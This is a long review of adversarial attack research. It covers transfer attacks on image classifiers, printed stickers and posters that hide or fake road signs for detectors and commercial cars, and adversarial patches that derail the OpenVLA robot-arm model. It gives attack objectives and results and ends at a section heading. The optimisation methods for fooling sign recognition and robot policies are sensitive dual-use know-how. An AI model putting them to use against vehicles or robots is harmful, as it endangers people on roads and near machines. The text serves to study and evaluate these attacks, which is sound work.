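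Targeted attacks have improved greatly since 2016, at least under the loose limit. In the 2026 benchmark, L2T was the strongest targeted attack from ResNet-50. It made Swin give the attacker's label for 84.3% of pictures and ViT for 41.5%, but the rate was only 0.2% against an adversarially trained victim. L2T uses a learned procedure to choose its random input changes and was designed for untargeted attacks. The plain ensemble of four convolutional networks, the remedy that Liu and colleagues had found, succeeded on less than 1% of pictures against every transformer.

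In most of these experiments, the surrogate and victim were trained on the same pictures, which should help the attacker a lot if fragile patterns in the data cause transfer. Zhao and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service with unknown training data. Its top label changed for 55% of the pictures under plain gradient descent and for 94% under the best generator. Those rates are high, but they include any change of label, even between near-synonyms, and the researchers did not test random noise to see how often the label changes without an attack. They used 100 pictures per attack, so each rate could be off by up to about 10 points.

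All these figures are averages over many pictures. A 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, summarised in *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether an individual perturbed picture will fool a victim model that the attacker has never been able to test.

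## Road signs: from printed stickers to commercial cars

In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether adversarial attacks could work on a real road. A perturbation on a sign has to keep working after it is printed and then filmed by a moving camera. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, reported that printed perturbations stopped working as the distance changed. Two other groups then made objects that fooled a classifier from many viewpoints, and attacks on robot arms still use their techniques. Years later, large tests on production cars showed that fooling a sign-recognition model in most video frames is often not enough to fool the car.

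### Perturbed signs at two distances

Lu, Sibai and colleagues attacked YOLO, an object detector. A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, while a detector has to find each object, draw a box around it and label what is inside. They photographed stop signs from a car and perturbed 100 of the pictures so that YOLO would find nothing. Then they printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. An A4 sheet is much smaller than a stop sign, so these distances correspond to several metres on a road. Subtracting their detection rates from 100% gives the share of signs that YOLO missed:

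| Printed sign | Missed at 0.5 m | Missed at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 35% | 72% |
| One large gradient step | 43% | 71% |
| Many small gradient steps | 71% | 73% |
| Search for the smallest effective change | 66% | 67% |

At half a metre, the two stronger attacks roughly doubled the number of missed signs. At a metre and a half, none of the attacks had a clear effect. YOLO is poor at finding small signs and missed 72% of the clean ones at that distance, but an effective attack could still have hidden the other 28%. Lu, Sibai and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the camera's fixed resolution. The perturbations consisted mostly of fine detail, which disappears when the sign takes up fewer pixels.

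Coarser perturbations behaved differently. The group produced them by altering 30 signs to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier, then tested the prints on YOLO. The one-step attack raised the share of missed signs from 33% to 53% at half a metre and from 70% to 93% at a metre and a half. The second increase amounts to only seven signs, but it suggests that the distance at which a pattern works best need not be the shortest. The test is also a small example of transfer from a classifier to a detector.

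Finally, they attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO labelled one perturbed sign a sports ball in two frames, but its output was otherwise similar for clean and perturbed prints. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would classify the sign correctly. However, they had computed each perturbation for a single picture and had not tried to make it work from other viewpoints. They left open whether a perturbation could work across viewpoints.

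### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, constructed such patterns and printed them in three dimensions. An ordinary targeted attack looks for a picture $x'$, close to the original $x$, that maximises $\log P(y_t\mid x')$, where $P$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label $y_t$. This objective ignores every other view of the object. Expectation over transformation replaces the single picture with an average over views:

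$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_t\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big].$$

For a solid object, $x$ is the colour pattern on its surface and $x'$ is the altered pattern. Each transformation $t$ turns the pattern into a picture that a camera might take, with its own distance, rotation, light and noise. The attacker draws these transformations from the distribution $T$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises visible change. LAB is a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people.

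Nobody can compute the average over all possible views, so the attacker estimates it afresh in each round:

1. Draw a batch of random views from $T$.
2. Render the object in each view with its current colours.
3. Work out for each view how the surface colours would have to change to raise the objective, and average these gradients.
4. Change the colours slightly in the average direction, then draw again.

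The third step needs a gradient passed back through the renderer. When the pose and the light are fixed, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so $t(x)=Mx+b$. The renderer supplies $M$ and $b$ for each new pose, and the chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the surface colours $x$.

The logarithm in the objective favours patterns that work consistently across viewing conditions. Suppose that one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 at one distance and 0.01 at two others, while a second gives it 0.6 at all three. The average log-probability is −3.07 for the first pattern and −0.51 for the second, so the optimiser selects the second. An attack optimised on a single picture taken at the first distance would have selected the first pattern, which is roughly the kind that Lu, Sibai and colleagues had printed.

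Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle whose target label was "rifle" and a baseball whose target was "espresso", then took 100 photographs of each from different positions. The classifier, Inception-v3, labelled the unaltered prints correctly every time. It called the altered turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16% and recognised a turtle in 2%. For the baseball, the corresponding figures were 59%, 31% and 10%. These results measure transfer from a renderer to real objects, because the attackers had optimised the colours entirely in simulation, but not transfer between models, because Inception-v3 was both surrogate and victim. In the renderer, 200 altered patterns for ten objects received their target label in 83.4% of random views on average, compared with 0.01% for the unaltered patterns. Two printed objects are too few to estimate how much this success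 rate typically falls in the real world.

The method accounts only for the variation that the attacker samples. For the printed objects, the simulated camera distance varied by no more than a fifth. That may be enough for someone walking around a turtle, but a car approaches a sign from tens of metres away. Athalye and colleagues state that they offer no guarantee outside the chosen distribution. Widening the distribution generally makes the pattern more visible, because it must work in more views. At the extreme, if $T$ includes replacing every pixel with a random value, no pattern can work. A high average success rate can also hide views from which the attack always fails.

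### Colours that a printer can reproduce

Athalye and colleagues treated a printer's colour errors as one more source of variation by including random errors in the red, green and blue channels in their distribution $T$. The finished pattern therefore still worked when its colours came out wrong. This was useful because their 3D printer's colours differed from one print to the next.

The other group to answer Lu, Sibai and colleagues kept unprintable colours out of the pattern. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used a non-printability score that Sharif and colleagues had devised for adversarial spectacle frames:

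$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\;\prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'| .$$

$R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the perturbation and $P$ is the set that the printer can reproduce. If a colour exactly matches a printable one, one factor in its product is zero, so it adds no penalty. For example, if the printer can produce only the grey shades 0.1 and 0.9, a shade of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while 0.85 adds 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375. The optimiser therefore moves each shade towards a printable one, unless the original shade helps the attack by more than its penalty.

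Eykholt and colleagues added this score to their version of the average over views:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big).$$

The mask $M_x$ confines the perturbation to chosen areas of the sign, such as a few rectangles that could pass for graffiti. $J$ is the loss measured against the wrong label $y^*$, so minimising it makes the classifier give that label. The pictures $x_i$ include synthetic variants and real photographs of the sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. $T_i$ distorts the pattern to fit each picture. Eykholt and colleagues thought purely synthetic transformations would miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that photographing every object many times is laborious, and that it is unclear how to extend the approach to three-dimensional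 objects.

### Stickers on a real stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues trained two sign classifiers. LISA-CNN learned 17 common US signs and GTSRB-CNN learned German ones, with US stop signs replacing the German ones. The attacks were white-box. One covered the whole sign with a poster that looked like a faded stop sign, and the others used only black and white stickers. The researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres), then filmed some of the signs from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour. The table gives the share of pictures that received the label the attackers wanted, a speed limit of 45 for LISA-CNN and of 80 for GTSRB-CNN:

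| Attack on the stop sign | Classifier | 15 fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not tested |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

LISA-CNN labelled the unaltered sign correctly in every picture, and GTSRB-CNN was right on 99.4% of the group's own stop-sign pictures, so ordinary errors explain almost none of the misclassifications of the altered signs. Some attacks succeeded only by a small margin. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, for example, LISA-CNN gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

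The attackers also had an easier task because they cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. With a partly random crop, LISA-CNN gave the target label for only about 70% of pictures and GTSRB-CNN for about 60%, though they still misclassified 90% and 100% of pictures, respectively.

### From classifiers to detectors

The next dispute was over cropping. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN, another widely used detector, on the other group's pictures and videos of stickered signs. Both detectors found the stickered signs about as well as real ones.

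They gave several reasons. Cropping tightly around the sign and resizing the image to a standard 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle before the classifier gets the picture. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are never quite accurate, so the sticker's position within the box varies slightly each time. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings, which the crop removes. A car needs a detector because its camera doesn't produce pictures of a single, neatly framed sign.

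The argument about cropping is sound, but the stickers may also have failed for another reason. Eykholt and colleagues had computed them on two small classifiers, and YOLO and Faster R-CNN were different networks trained on different data. The stickers might have failed on any unfamiliar model, as perturbations often do between image classifiers. The experiment showed that these stickers did not transfer to detectors. It was still unknown whether stickers made for a detector would work, and Lu, Sibai and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet made any that did.

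They soon closed part of the gap themselves. In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, presented physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although the perturbations had to be large. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, then adapted their own method to make a stop sign disappear from YOLO v2. This detector divides the picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, and the sign counts as found if any box reports it with enough confidence. The attackers therefore minimised the highest stop-sign probability among all the boxes,

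$$J_d=\max_{s,b}\;P(\text{stop sign in box } b \text{ of cell } s),$$

while varying the size, position and perspective of the sign in the picture.

Indoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 85.6% of video frames with the poster and 85% with the stickers. Outdoors, it missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers. The poster also transferred to Faster R-CNN, which missed the sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. These figures include any frames in which the detector would have missed a clean sign. Moving outdoors lowered the poster's miss rate by 13 points on the surrogate, YOLO v2, and by almost 46 on Faster R-CNN. A pattern that barely fools an unfamiliar model probably fails more easily when the light and background change, so changing both the model and the surroundings can weaken an attack more than changing either alone. This comparison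 covers only one poster and two detectors, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

By 2018, researchers had shown that physical patterns can fool a detector from many viewpoints, but it was still unclear whether they could fool a car.

### Thirty tests on four car models

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested attacks meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from commercial cars. They tested four car models, which they keep anonymous, from leading brands in the United States. The systems in these cars account for at least a third of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the country in 2023.

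Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three hiding attacks that earlier papers had shown to transfer between models in the physical world: RP2, from Eykholt and colleagues; SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018); and FTE, from a 2022 paper by Jia and colleagues, who had already reported success on a commercial car. They computed each attack on YOLO v5 and again on Faster R-CNN, placed the results on signs outdoors on sunny afternoons and drove the cars past. An attack failed if the dashboard displayed the correct sign.

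Of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign, 28 failed, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, far below what the earlier papers had reported for academic models. But an attack succeeded every time against one function of one car. That function was more vulnerable to transferred attacks than academic models usually are, so not all commercial systems are more robust.

An attack can succeed 100% of the time on one commercial car and almost never on others, because manufacturers train their own networks and don't publish them, so each car is a different target. Driving past the same sign again measures the success rate on that car's system more precisely, but doesn't test the attack on any other system. FTE had earlier worked on a commercial car, but Wang, Xie and colleagues found that this success did not carry over to the range of cars and sign types they tested. A demonstration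 on one vehicle can show that an attack is possible, but it is very weak evidence about other vehicles.

### What a car remembers

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that much of the shortfall comes from an unexpected design they call spatial memorisation. A car with this design stores a sign and its location until it no longer needs to respond to the sign, for example because it has driven past. When they showed a car a stop sign for one second and then hid it, the car still had the sign and its location stored 60 seconds later. Three of the four car models behaved this way.

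This kind of memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If the car detects it even once, the sign is stored, and hiding it afterwards makes no difference. The same memory makes it easier to show the car a false sign, since one detection is enough.

Suppose that a car takes 20 frames on its approach and that the frames are independent. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames hides it in all 20 with probability

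$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12 ,$$

so the car misses the sign on only 12% of drives. A much weaker attack that makes a false sign appear in just 10% of frames succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88 .$$

Measured by frames, the first attack looks nine times as strong as the second. Measured by drives, it is about a seventh as strong.

Real frames aren't independent, because neighbouring ones are nearly identical. How this changes the result depends on what makes the attack fail. If the attack works on some days and not others, for example because of the light, a 90% hiding rate could mean that the sign stays hidden on 90% of drives. If success depends on distance, the outcome may be the same on every drive. Wang, Xie and colleagues give the example of an attack that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. It succeeds in 50% of frames,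 whether it hides a sign or creates a false one. With memorisation, the hiding attack succeeds on 0% of drives and the false sign on 100%. The 2017 experiments had already found that a perturbation's effect changes with distance, so this second pattern is more worrying for anyone who relies on frame rates.

OpenVLA has no such memory, so a patch near a robot arm doesn't have to override a correct reading from a second earlier. Results from cars may therefore understate how effective the patch can be.

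### Success in frames and success on the road

Most earlier papers measured an attack's success by counting frames. *Seeing isn't Believing*, for instance, defines the success rate as the fraction of frames in which the attack fools the detector. This is a model-level measure, which describes only the detector, while a system-level measure describes how the whole car responds to the detector's output.

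Wang, Xie and colleagues propose system-level measures that take memorisation into account. They divide the approach into stretches of length $v\cdot t$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the shortest time in which it can memorise a sign. A hiding attack succeeds only if it works in every stretch, and a false sign succeeds if it works in any. Write $h_i$ and $a_i$ for the probability that the hiding attack and the false sign, respectively, work in stretch $i$ of $m$. If the stretches are independent, the rates for a whole drive are

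$$F_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{m}h_i ,\qquad F_{\text{false}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-a_i).$$

For equal probabilities, $F_{\text{false}}$ can never be lower than $F_{\text{hide}}$, so hiding a sign is at least as hard as faking one. Under these formulas, success also depends on speed. In an illustrative case, a car approaches a sign over 30 metres, the memorisation time is 0.3 seconds, and a hiding attack works in each stretch with probability 0.9. The sign then stays hidden on 35% of drives at 10 metres per second (ten stretches) and on 59% at 20 metres per second (five stretches). The 2018 poster hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 72.5% of outdoor frames, but it would hide the sign on only 20% of drives if it had that chance in each of five independent stretches.

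When Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated earlier results with their measures, the differences were large:

- The success of white-box hiding attacks can fall from about 56% at the model level to about 7% at the system level.
- For hiding attacks that have to transfer to another model, the system-level rate can be as low as about 13%.
- The gap between hiding a sign and faking one can exceed 93 percentage points. Counting frames can even reverse the order and make hiding look like the easier of the two.
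- A change in the design of an attack that adds more than 20 points at the model level may add only one at the system level.

The last result matters when comparing attack methods, because an apparent improvement may come entirely from frames in which the car has already memorised the sign. All four results are calculated from how well attacks performed on academic models. They assume a car with this kind of memory, so they don't apply to the one car model in the test that lacked it. Memorisation also doesn't fully explain the 28 failures on real cars, since an attack that simply failed to transfer would look the same on the dashboard, and the test could not separate the two.

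### False signs on production cars

If one detection is enough, attackers should do better with false signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two production cars. Two of the researchers also worked on the NDSS study. Their method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to draw an image that could pass for street art or a logo, such as a shape like a stop sign with a ghost painted on it. It then adjusts the image until YOLO v5, the surrogate, detects a sign in it. A second term in the objective keeps the image close to its description, so that the word "STOP" doesn't reappear.

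The team printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and placed them ahead of the car or off to the side. Some posters imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and others a "children crossing" sign. Each car drove past ten times in each arrangement while an experimenter in the back watched the displays. Between runs, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, since a sign left over from the previous run would have counted as a success. The displays showed the false sign in 97% of runs.

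This is almost the reverse of the 6.67% for hiding attacks, and the difference is in the direction one would expect from memorisation. But the two studies used different attacks and signs, and nobody has shown how much each difference contributed. A fair test would try the older false-sign attacks and DiffSign on the same cars. In a digital comparison, the older method transferred much worse. The false stop sign from SIB, computed on YOLO v3, fooled that detector in 98.6% of 1,000 composed scenes but fooled seven other detectors in only 0.5% to 20.4%. DiffSign reached 82.2% on its surrogate and between 42.0% and 100% on the others. None of the background scenes contained a real stop sign.

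When the team removed the part of the objective that makes YOLO v5 detect a sign, the pictures were detected as stop signs in only 0.9% of scenes, so the optimisation is essential and looking like a sign is not enough. They report no such control on the cars. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. People relied mostly on the lettering, while the detectors depended more on shape and colour. The posters often keep something of both, which may be why they transfer so well, since any detector trained on real signs has to learn those features. Ma and colleagues describe the reasons for the transfer as poorly understood.

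Results in the digital scenes did not reliably predict results outdoors. DETR, a transformer-based detector, mistook the false stop sign for a real one in 42.0% of the composed scenes but in 99% of frames in a physical test on a sunny day, with the camera facing the poster directly. YOLO v4 was fooled more often in the scenes (78.6%) than outdoors (64%). The stop-sign poster fooled YOLO v5 in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues argue that the poster would still succeed every time at night against a car that memorises signs. This is plausible, but they did not test it on a car at night.

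A car that shows a sign on its dashboard also won't necessarily brake for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each attack. The simulated car stopped for the DiffSign poster every time and never for SIB or for two versions of an earlier method based on text-to-image models. In outdoor recordings, YOLO v3 recognised the DiffSign poster from as far as 30 metres, but the SIB pattern only from about 15 metres, even though SIB's makers had computed the pattern on that detector. Ma and colleagues conclude that the older patterns took effect too late to influence the car's decision. A brief detection may be enough to put a false sign on the display, but the car stops only if the detection comes early enough and lasts over many frames.

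## The first patches against OpenVLA, in simulation and on an arm

OpenVLA turns every frame into a new movement, unlike a car that can ignore the next few frames once it has stored a sign. Wang, Han and colleagues computed the first adversarial patches designed for this kind of model in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which they call the first systematic study of the subject. They released it in November 2024 and presented a revised version at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2025. Several results changed a great deal between the two versions, and the result on a real arm comes from the first.

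### Why a wrong bin is not enough

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes the label. The obvious equivalent for OpenVLA is to lower the probability of the correct action token. Wang and colleagues use this as their baseline and call it the untargeted manipulation attack (UMA).

UMA's objective scores every wrong token equally, regardless of how much it changes the movement. A token for the neighbouring bin produces almost the same movement, and the model can correct the difference in the next frame, but a token for a bin at the far end of the scale can send the arm in the opposite direction at full speed. The three objectives that Wang and colleagues designed measure the movement instead.

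### Largest error, wrong direction, chosen movement

*UADA*, the untargeted action discrepancy attack, aims for the largest possible error. For each attacked component $i$ of the command, it takes whichever end of the range is farther from the correct value. It then numbers the bins from 1/256 to 1, averages these numbers using the model's own probabilities as weights, and pulls the average towards the far end:

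$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{i}\big(s_i-y_i^{\text{far}}\big)^2,\qquad s_i=\sum_{b=1}^{256}p_{i,b}\,\frac{b}{256}.$$

On a scale from −1 to +1, a command of +0.5 corresponds to a label of about 0.75, and the far end, −1, to 0.004. If all the probability moves to the next bin, the squared distance to the far end's label drops only from 0.557 to 0.551. If it all moves to the far end, the distance drops to zero. The optimiser can therefore keep reducing this distance after the token has changed.

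The average is only a proxy for the arm's movement, because the model executes the most probable bin. If a patch moves 40% of the probability to the far end and leaves 60% on the correct bin, the squared distance falls to 0.20, but the arm moves as before.

*UPA*, the untargeted position-aware attack, works on the three numbers that shift the gripper. Write $a$ for the correct shift and $a^{\text{adv}}$ for the shift under attack. UPA minimises

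$$\alpha\cos\big(a^{\text{adv}},a\big)+\beta\,\frac{1}{\|a^{\text{adv}}-a\|_2}.$$

The first term is lowest when the gripper moves directly away from where it should go, and the second gets smaller as the two shifts grow further apart. A small error in direction, repeated in every frame, can take the gripper a long way off course. UADA has much the same effect. When a component's range is symmetric around zero, the farther end always has the opposite sign, so UADA also reverses the movement and makes it as large as possible.

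The targeted manipulation attack (*TMA*) raises the probability of a token chosen in advance. In the main experiments this token encodes zero, so the gripper stops moving along an axis or turning about it.

UADA and TMA need probabilities over bins, which π0 does not have. Wang, Xu and Li (2026) therefore left π0 out when they tested all of these attacks in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*.

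### Normalised action discrepancy

Since a failure rate doesn't show how large the errors were, Wang and colleagues also measure the normalised action discrepancy (NAD), which is the error in the command as a share of the largest error possible:

$$\mathrm{NAD}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{|a_i^{\text{adv}}-a_i|}{\max\big(a_i-a_i^{\min},\;a_i^{\max}-a_i\big)} ,$$

where $I$ is the set of attacked components. If the correct command is +0.5 and the patched model outputs +0.2, the error is 0.3 out of a possible 1.5, so the NAD is 20%.

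Wang and colleagues tested each patch on four victim models but report only one NAD for it, and they discuss the measure in connection with validation data. NAD therefore seems to describe the surrogate's errors on recorded images rather than the arm's movements in the simulator.

### Results in the simulator

The surrogate in this experiment was the copy of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO's Long suite. Wang and colleagues varied the patch's angle and skew during optimisation, much as the makers of adversarial road signs had done. In the tests, though, they pasted it into the frame unchanged, at a fixed place in each suite where it covered neither the robot nor any object. The patch took up 5% of the picture. The table gives failure rates from 500 episodes per suite, with each attack aimed at the three position components:

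| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long (surrogate) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.8% | 14.8% | 21.0% | 48.4% | 28.3% |
| UMA (baseline) | 100% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| UADA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| UPA | 96.2% | 77.8% | 88.0% | 96.8% | 89.7% |
| TMA (all three at zero) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

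Under UADA, the robot failed in all 2,000 episodes. Random noise of the same size adds only about 5 percentage points to the clean failure rate, so nearly all of the effect comes from the optimisation. The attack is white-box only on the Long suite. On the other suites the patch transferred, but only to models closely related to the surrogate.

The baseline caused almost as many failures as UADA, which is surprising after the argument about bins. Its NAD was 11.4%, so it produced much larger errors than a shift to the next bin. Perhaps the network gives neighbouring bins similar scores, so that lowering the probability of one lowers the others. UADA raised the NAD to 17.9%. Wang and colleagues saw the arm stray much further from its path under UADA than under UMA, which could make UADA more dangerous, but the failure rates are too close to 100% to show a difference. UPA had a higher NAD (14.5%)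 than UMA but caused fewer failures.

TMA's results varied with the part of the command it attacked. Holding a single position component at zero caused 99% to 100% of episodes to fail. Stopping rotation about the x-axis caused 67.6% to fail on average, and only 37.4% on Object. Wang and colleagues explain that picking up a bowl doesn't require this rotation, so a patch can control it completely without making the task fail.

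They also tried to force a fixed movement along the first axis, at half or full strength in either direction. This appears to be harder than stopping the arm. Failure rates were between 74.2% and 87.8%, lower than for a target of zero but above the 23.5% with no patch. The commands missed these targets by 0.05 to 0.13 on average, compared with 0.02 for a target of zero in the 2024 version.

Another group, Wang, Xu and Li, later reproduced the main simulator result with a different surrogate copy and patches computed on the Spatial suite. Without a patch, OpenVLA failed in 22% to 32% of episodes on three suites and in 47% on Long. With a UPA patch, it failed in 90% to 98% of episodes on those three suites and in 99% on Long. With a UADA patch, it failed in every episode on all four.

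### What "physical setting" means

Wang and colleagues' second set of results, for a "physical setting", comes from their real-to-sim test, in which only the images used to compute the patch are real. On their project page, the videos under "Physical Setup" all show LIBERO suites, and the real arm appears under a separate heading, "Real-world Impact". Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, use "physical" in the same sense and report their tests on a real Franka arm separately.

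The failure rates without a patch and with random noise are the same as in the previous table, 23.5% and 28.3% on average:

| Patch computed on BridgeData V2 | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMA (baseline) | 96.6% | 56.4% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 78.8% |
| UADA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| UPA | 95.6% | 57.0% | 57.2% | 72.8% | 70.7% |
| TMA (all three at zero) | 96.4% | 83.6% | 74.4% | 91.8% | 86.6% |

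Three of the attacks lost between 13 and 21 points when both the images and the model weights changed, while UADA lost nothing. The results for single components suggest how the other three failed. The TMA patch meant to stop vertical movement made only 30.2% of Object episodes fail, compared with 14.8% under random noise. A gripper that cannot move up or down cannot pick up a can, so in most episodes the patch did not hold the vertical command at zero.

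Han and colleagues used a natural-looking picture with no attack in it as a control, which is stricter than random noise. With this picture pasted in, the average failure rate rose from 23.5% to 39.5%. On Object it rose from 11.6% to 38.0%, which is more than the vertical TMA patch achieved. The comparison is rough because their no-patch figures match Wang and colleagues' to the decimal, which suggests they copied the baseline instead of rerunning it. Still, UPA's 57.0% on Object looks much less impressive next to 38.0% than next to 14.8%.

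UADA's perfect score also needs some caution. The average failure rates in this setting changed a lot between the two versions of the study:

| Patch computed on BridgeData V2 | November 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| UMA (baseline) | 58.5% | 78.8% |
| UADA | 57.0% | 100% |
| UPA | 60.9% | 70.7% |
| TMA (first axis at zero) | 89.1% | 68.7% |

The 2024 version of UADA minimised the reciprocal of the relative error and produced a failure rate of 32.1% on Goal, only 11 points above the clean rate. The new formula probably accounts for much of the improvement. But the failure rates for UMA and UPA also rose, with the same NAD as before, and the rate for TMA fell by 20 points. Wang and colleagues had also changed the test, replacing nine slightly different patch positions with a single fixed one and running more episodes. If such changes can move a result by 20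 points in either direction, smaller differences are weak evidence that one attack is better than another. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later tested these objectives on 12 victim models of several designs and found them far weaker.

### One hundred trials on a UR10e

For the hardware test, Wang and colleagues used a UR10e, an industrial arm made by Universal Robots, with a two-finger gripper and one fixed webcam with an over-the-shoulder view. They ran 100 trials with a UADA patch and report an attack success rate of just over 43%. The main text describes three kinds of task (grasping, placing and manipulation), while the supplement lists four tasks: placing a carrot on a plate, placing corn on a plate, dropping the carrot in a bowl, and turning a pot the right way up. When the attack worked, the arm moved erratically, which Wang and colleagues consider a danger to people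 nearby.

The supplement doesn't name the model that controlled the arm, but it was presumably OpenVLA. BridgeData V2 was recorded on a different arm, the WidowX, so the team may have had to fine-tune the model for the UR10e. In that case the patch had to work despite a change of weights as well as printing, lighting and a real camera, and which of these weakened it can't be determined from the result.

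The supplement also gives no clean failure rate. Wang and colleagues say they considered only tasks on which the model operates successfully and excluded failures. This selection makes a high clean failure rate unlikely, but doesn't reduce it to zero. Suppose the model puts the carrot on the plate in 80% of attempts, and chance decides which. If the researchers keep only the set-ups in which it succeeded once, it will still fail in 20% of them on the next attempt, even without a patch.

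What 43% means depends on this missing number. Write $F_a$ for the failure rate under attack and $F_c$ for the clean rate. If the patch never helps the robot, the share of otherwise successful episodes that it spoils is

$$\frac{F_a-F_c}{1-F_c}.$$

If the arm never fails without the patch, the patch spoils 43% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. If the arm fails 20% of the time without the patch, that share drops to 29%, and if it fails 30% of the time, to 19%. Chance adds about 10 points of uncertainty either way, since there were only 100 trials. A harmless print in the same spot might also have caused some failures, and Wang and colleagues don't report testing one on the arm. The patch probably did disrupt the robot, but the effect could be anywhere from modest to large.

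This 43% already appears in the 2024 version, before the new formula, so it isn't directly comparable with UADA's 100% in the simulator. In that version, Wang and colleagues compare it with 85.9%, the old formula's result on Spatial, the suite where it did best. The old formula's average over all four suites was 57.0%, only 14 points higher than the result on the arm. The simulated and real tasks also differ, so none of these gaps isolates the effect of moving to a real robot.

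Wang, Xu and Li provide a cleaner measurement of one of these attacks on a real arm. They ran OpenVLA on a WidowX AI arm with the instruction to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. The arm failed in 1 of 20 trials without a patch and in 15 of 20 with a UPA patch. Chance can't explain a difference that large, even in so few trials. They tested only one task and report no trials with a harmless patch, but the result shows that UPA, the weakest of the attacks in the simulator, can disrupt a real arm.

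### Transfer to LLaRA

All the victims in the LIBERO tests were versions of OpenVLA. For a test on a different model, Wang and colleagues chose LLaRA, another policy built on a vision-language model, and pasted the OpenVLA patches into the corner of the picture in VIMA, a different simulator with four levels of difficulty. The supplement gives these failure rates:

| Patch | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
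|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 11.9% | 20.8% | 66.2% |
| UADA from LIBERO | 15.0% | 18.8% | 27.1% | 71.3% |
| UPA from LIBERO | 15.9% | 19.1% | 28.8% | 71.1% |
| UADA from BridgeData V2 | 16.3% | 27.2% | 28.5% | 76.1% |
| UPA from BridgeData V2 | 12.7% | 25.6% | 28.7% | 72.1% |

Wang and colleagues describe the increases as significant. Every patch raised LLaRA's failure rate at every level, including four UMA patches that the table omits, but the average increase across levels was only 5 to 10 points. The test did not include a random-noise patch. On OpenVLA, noise alone added 5 points and a harmless picture added 16, so LLaRA may simply have been reacting to an unfamiliar object in the corner. An attack that makes OpenVLA fail every time barely affects LLaRA, much as perturbations often fail to transfer between unrelated image classifiers.

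### Patch size and four defences

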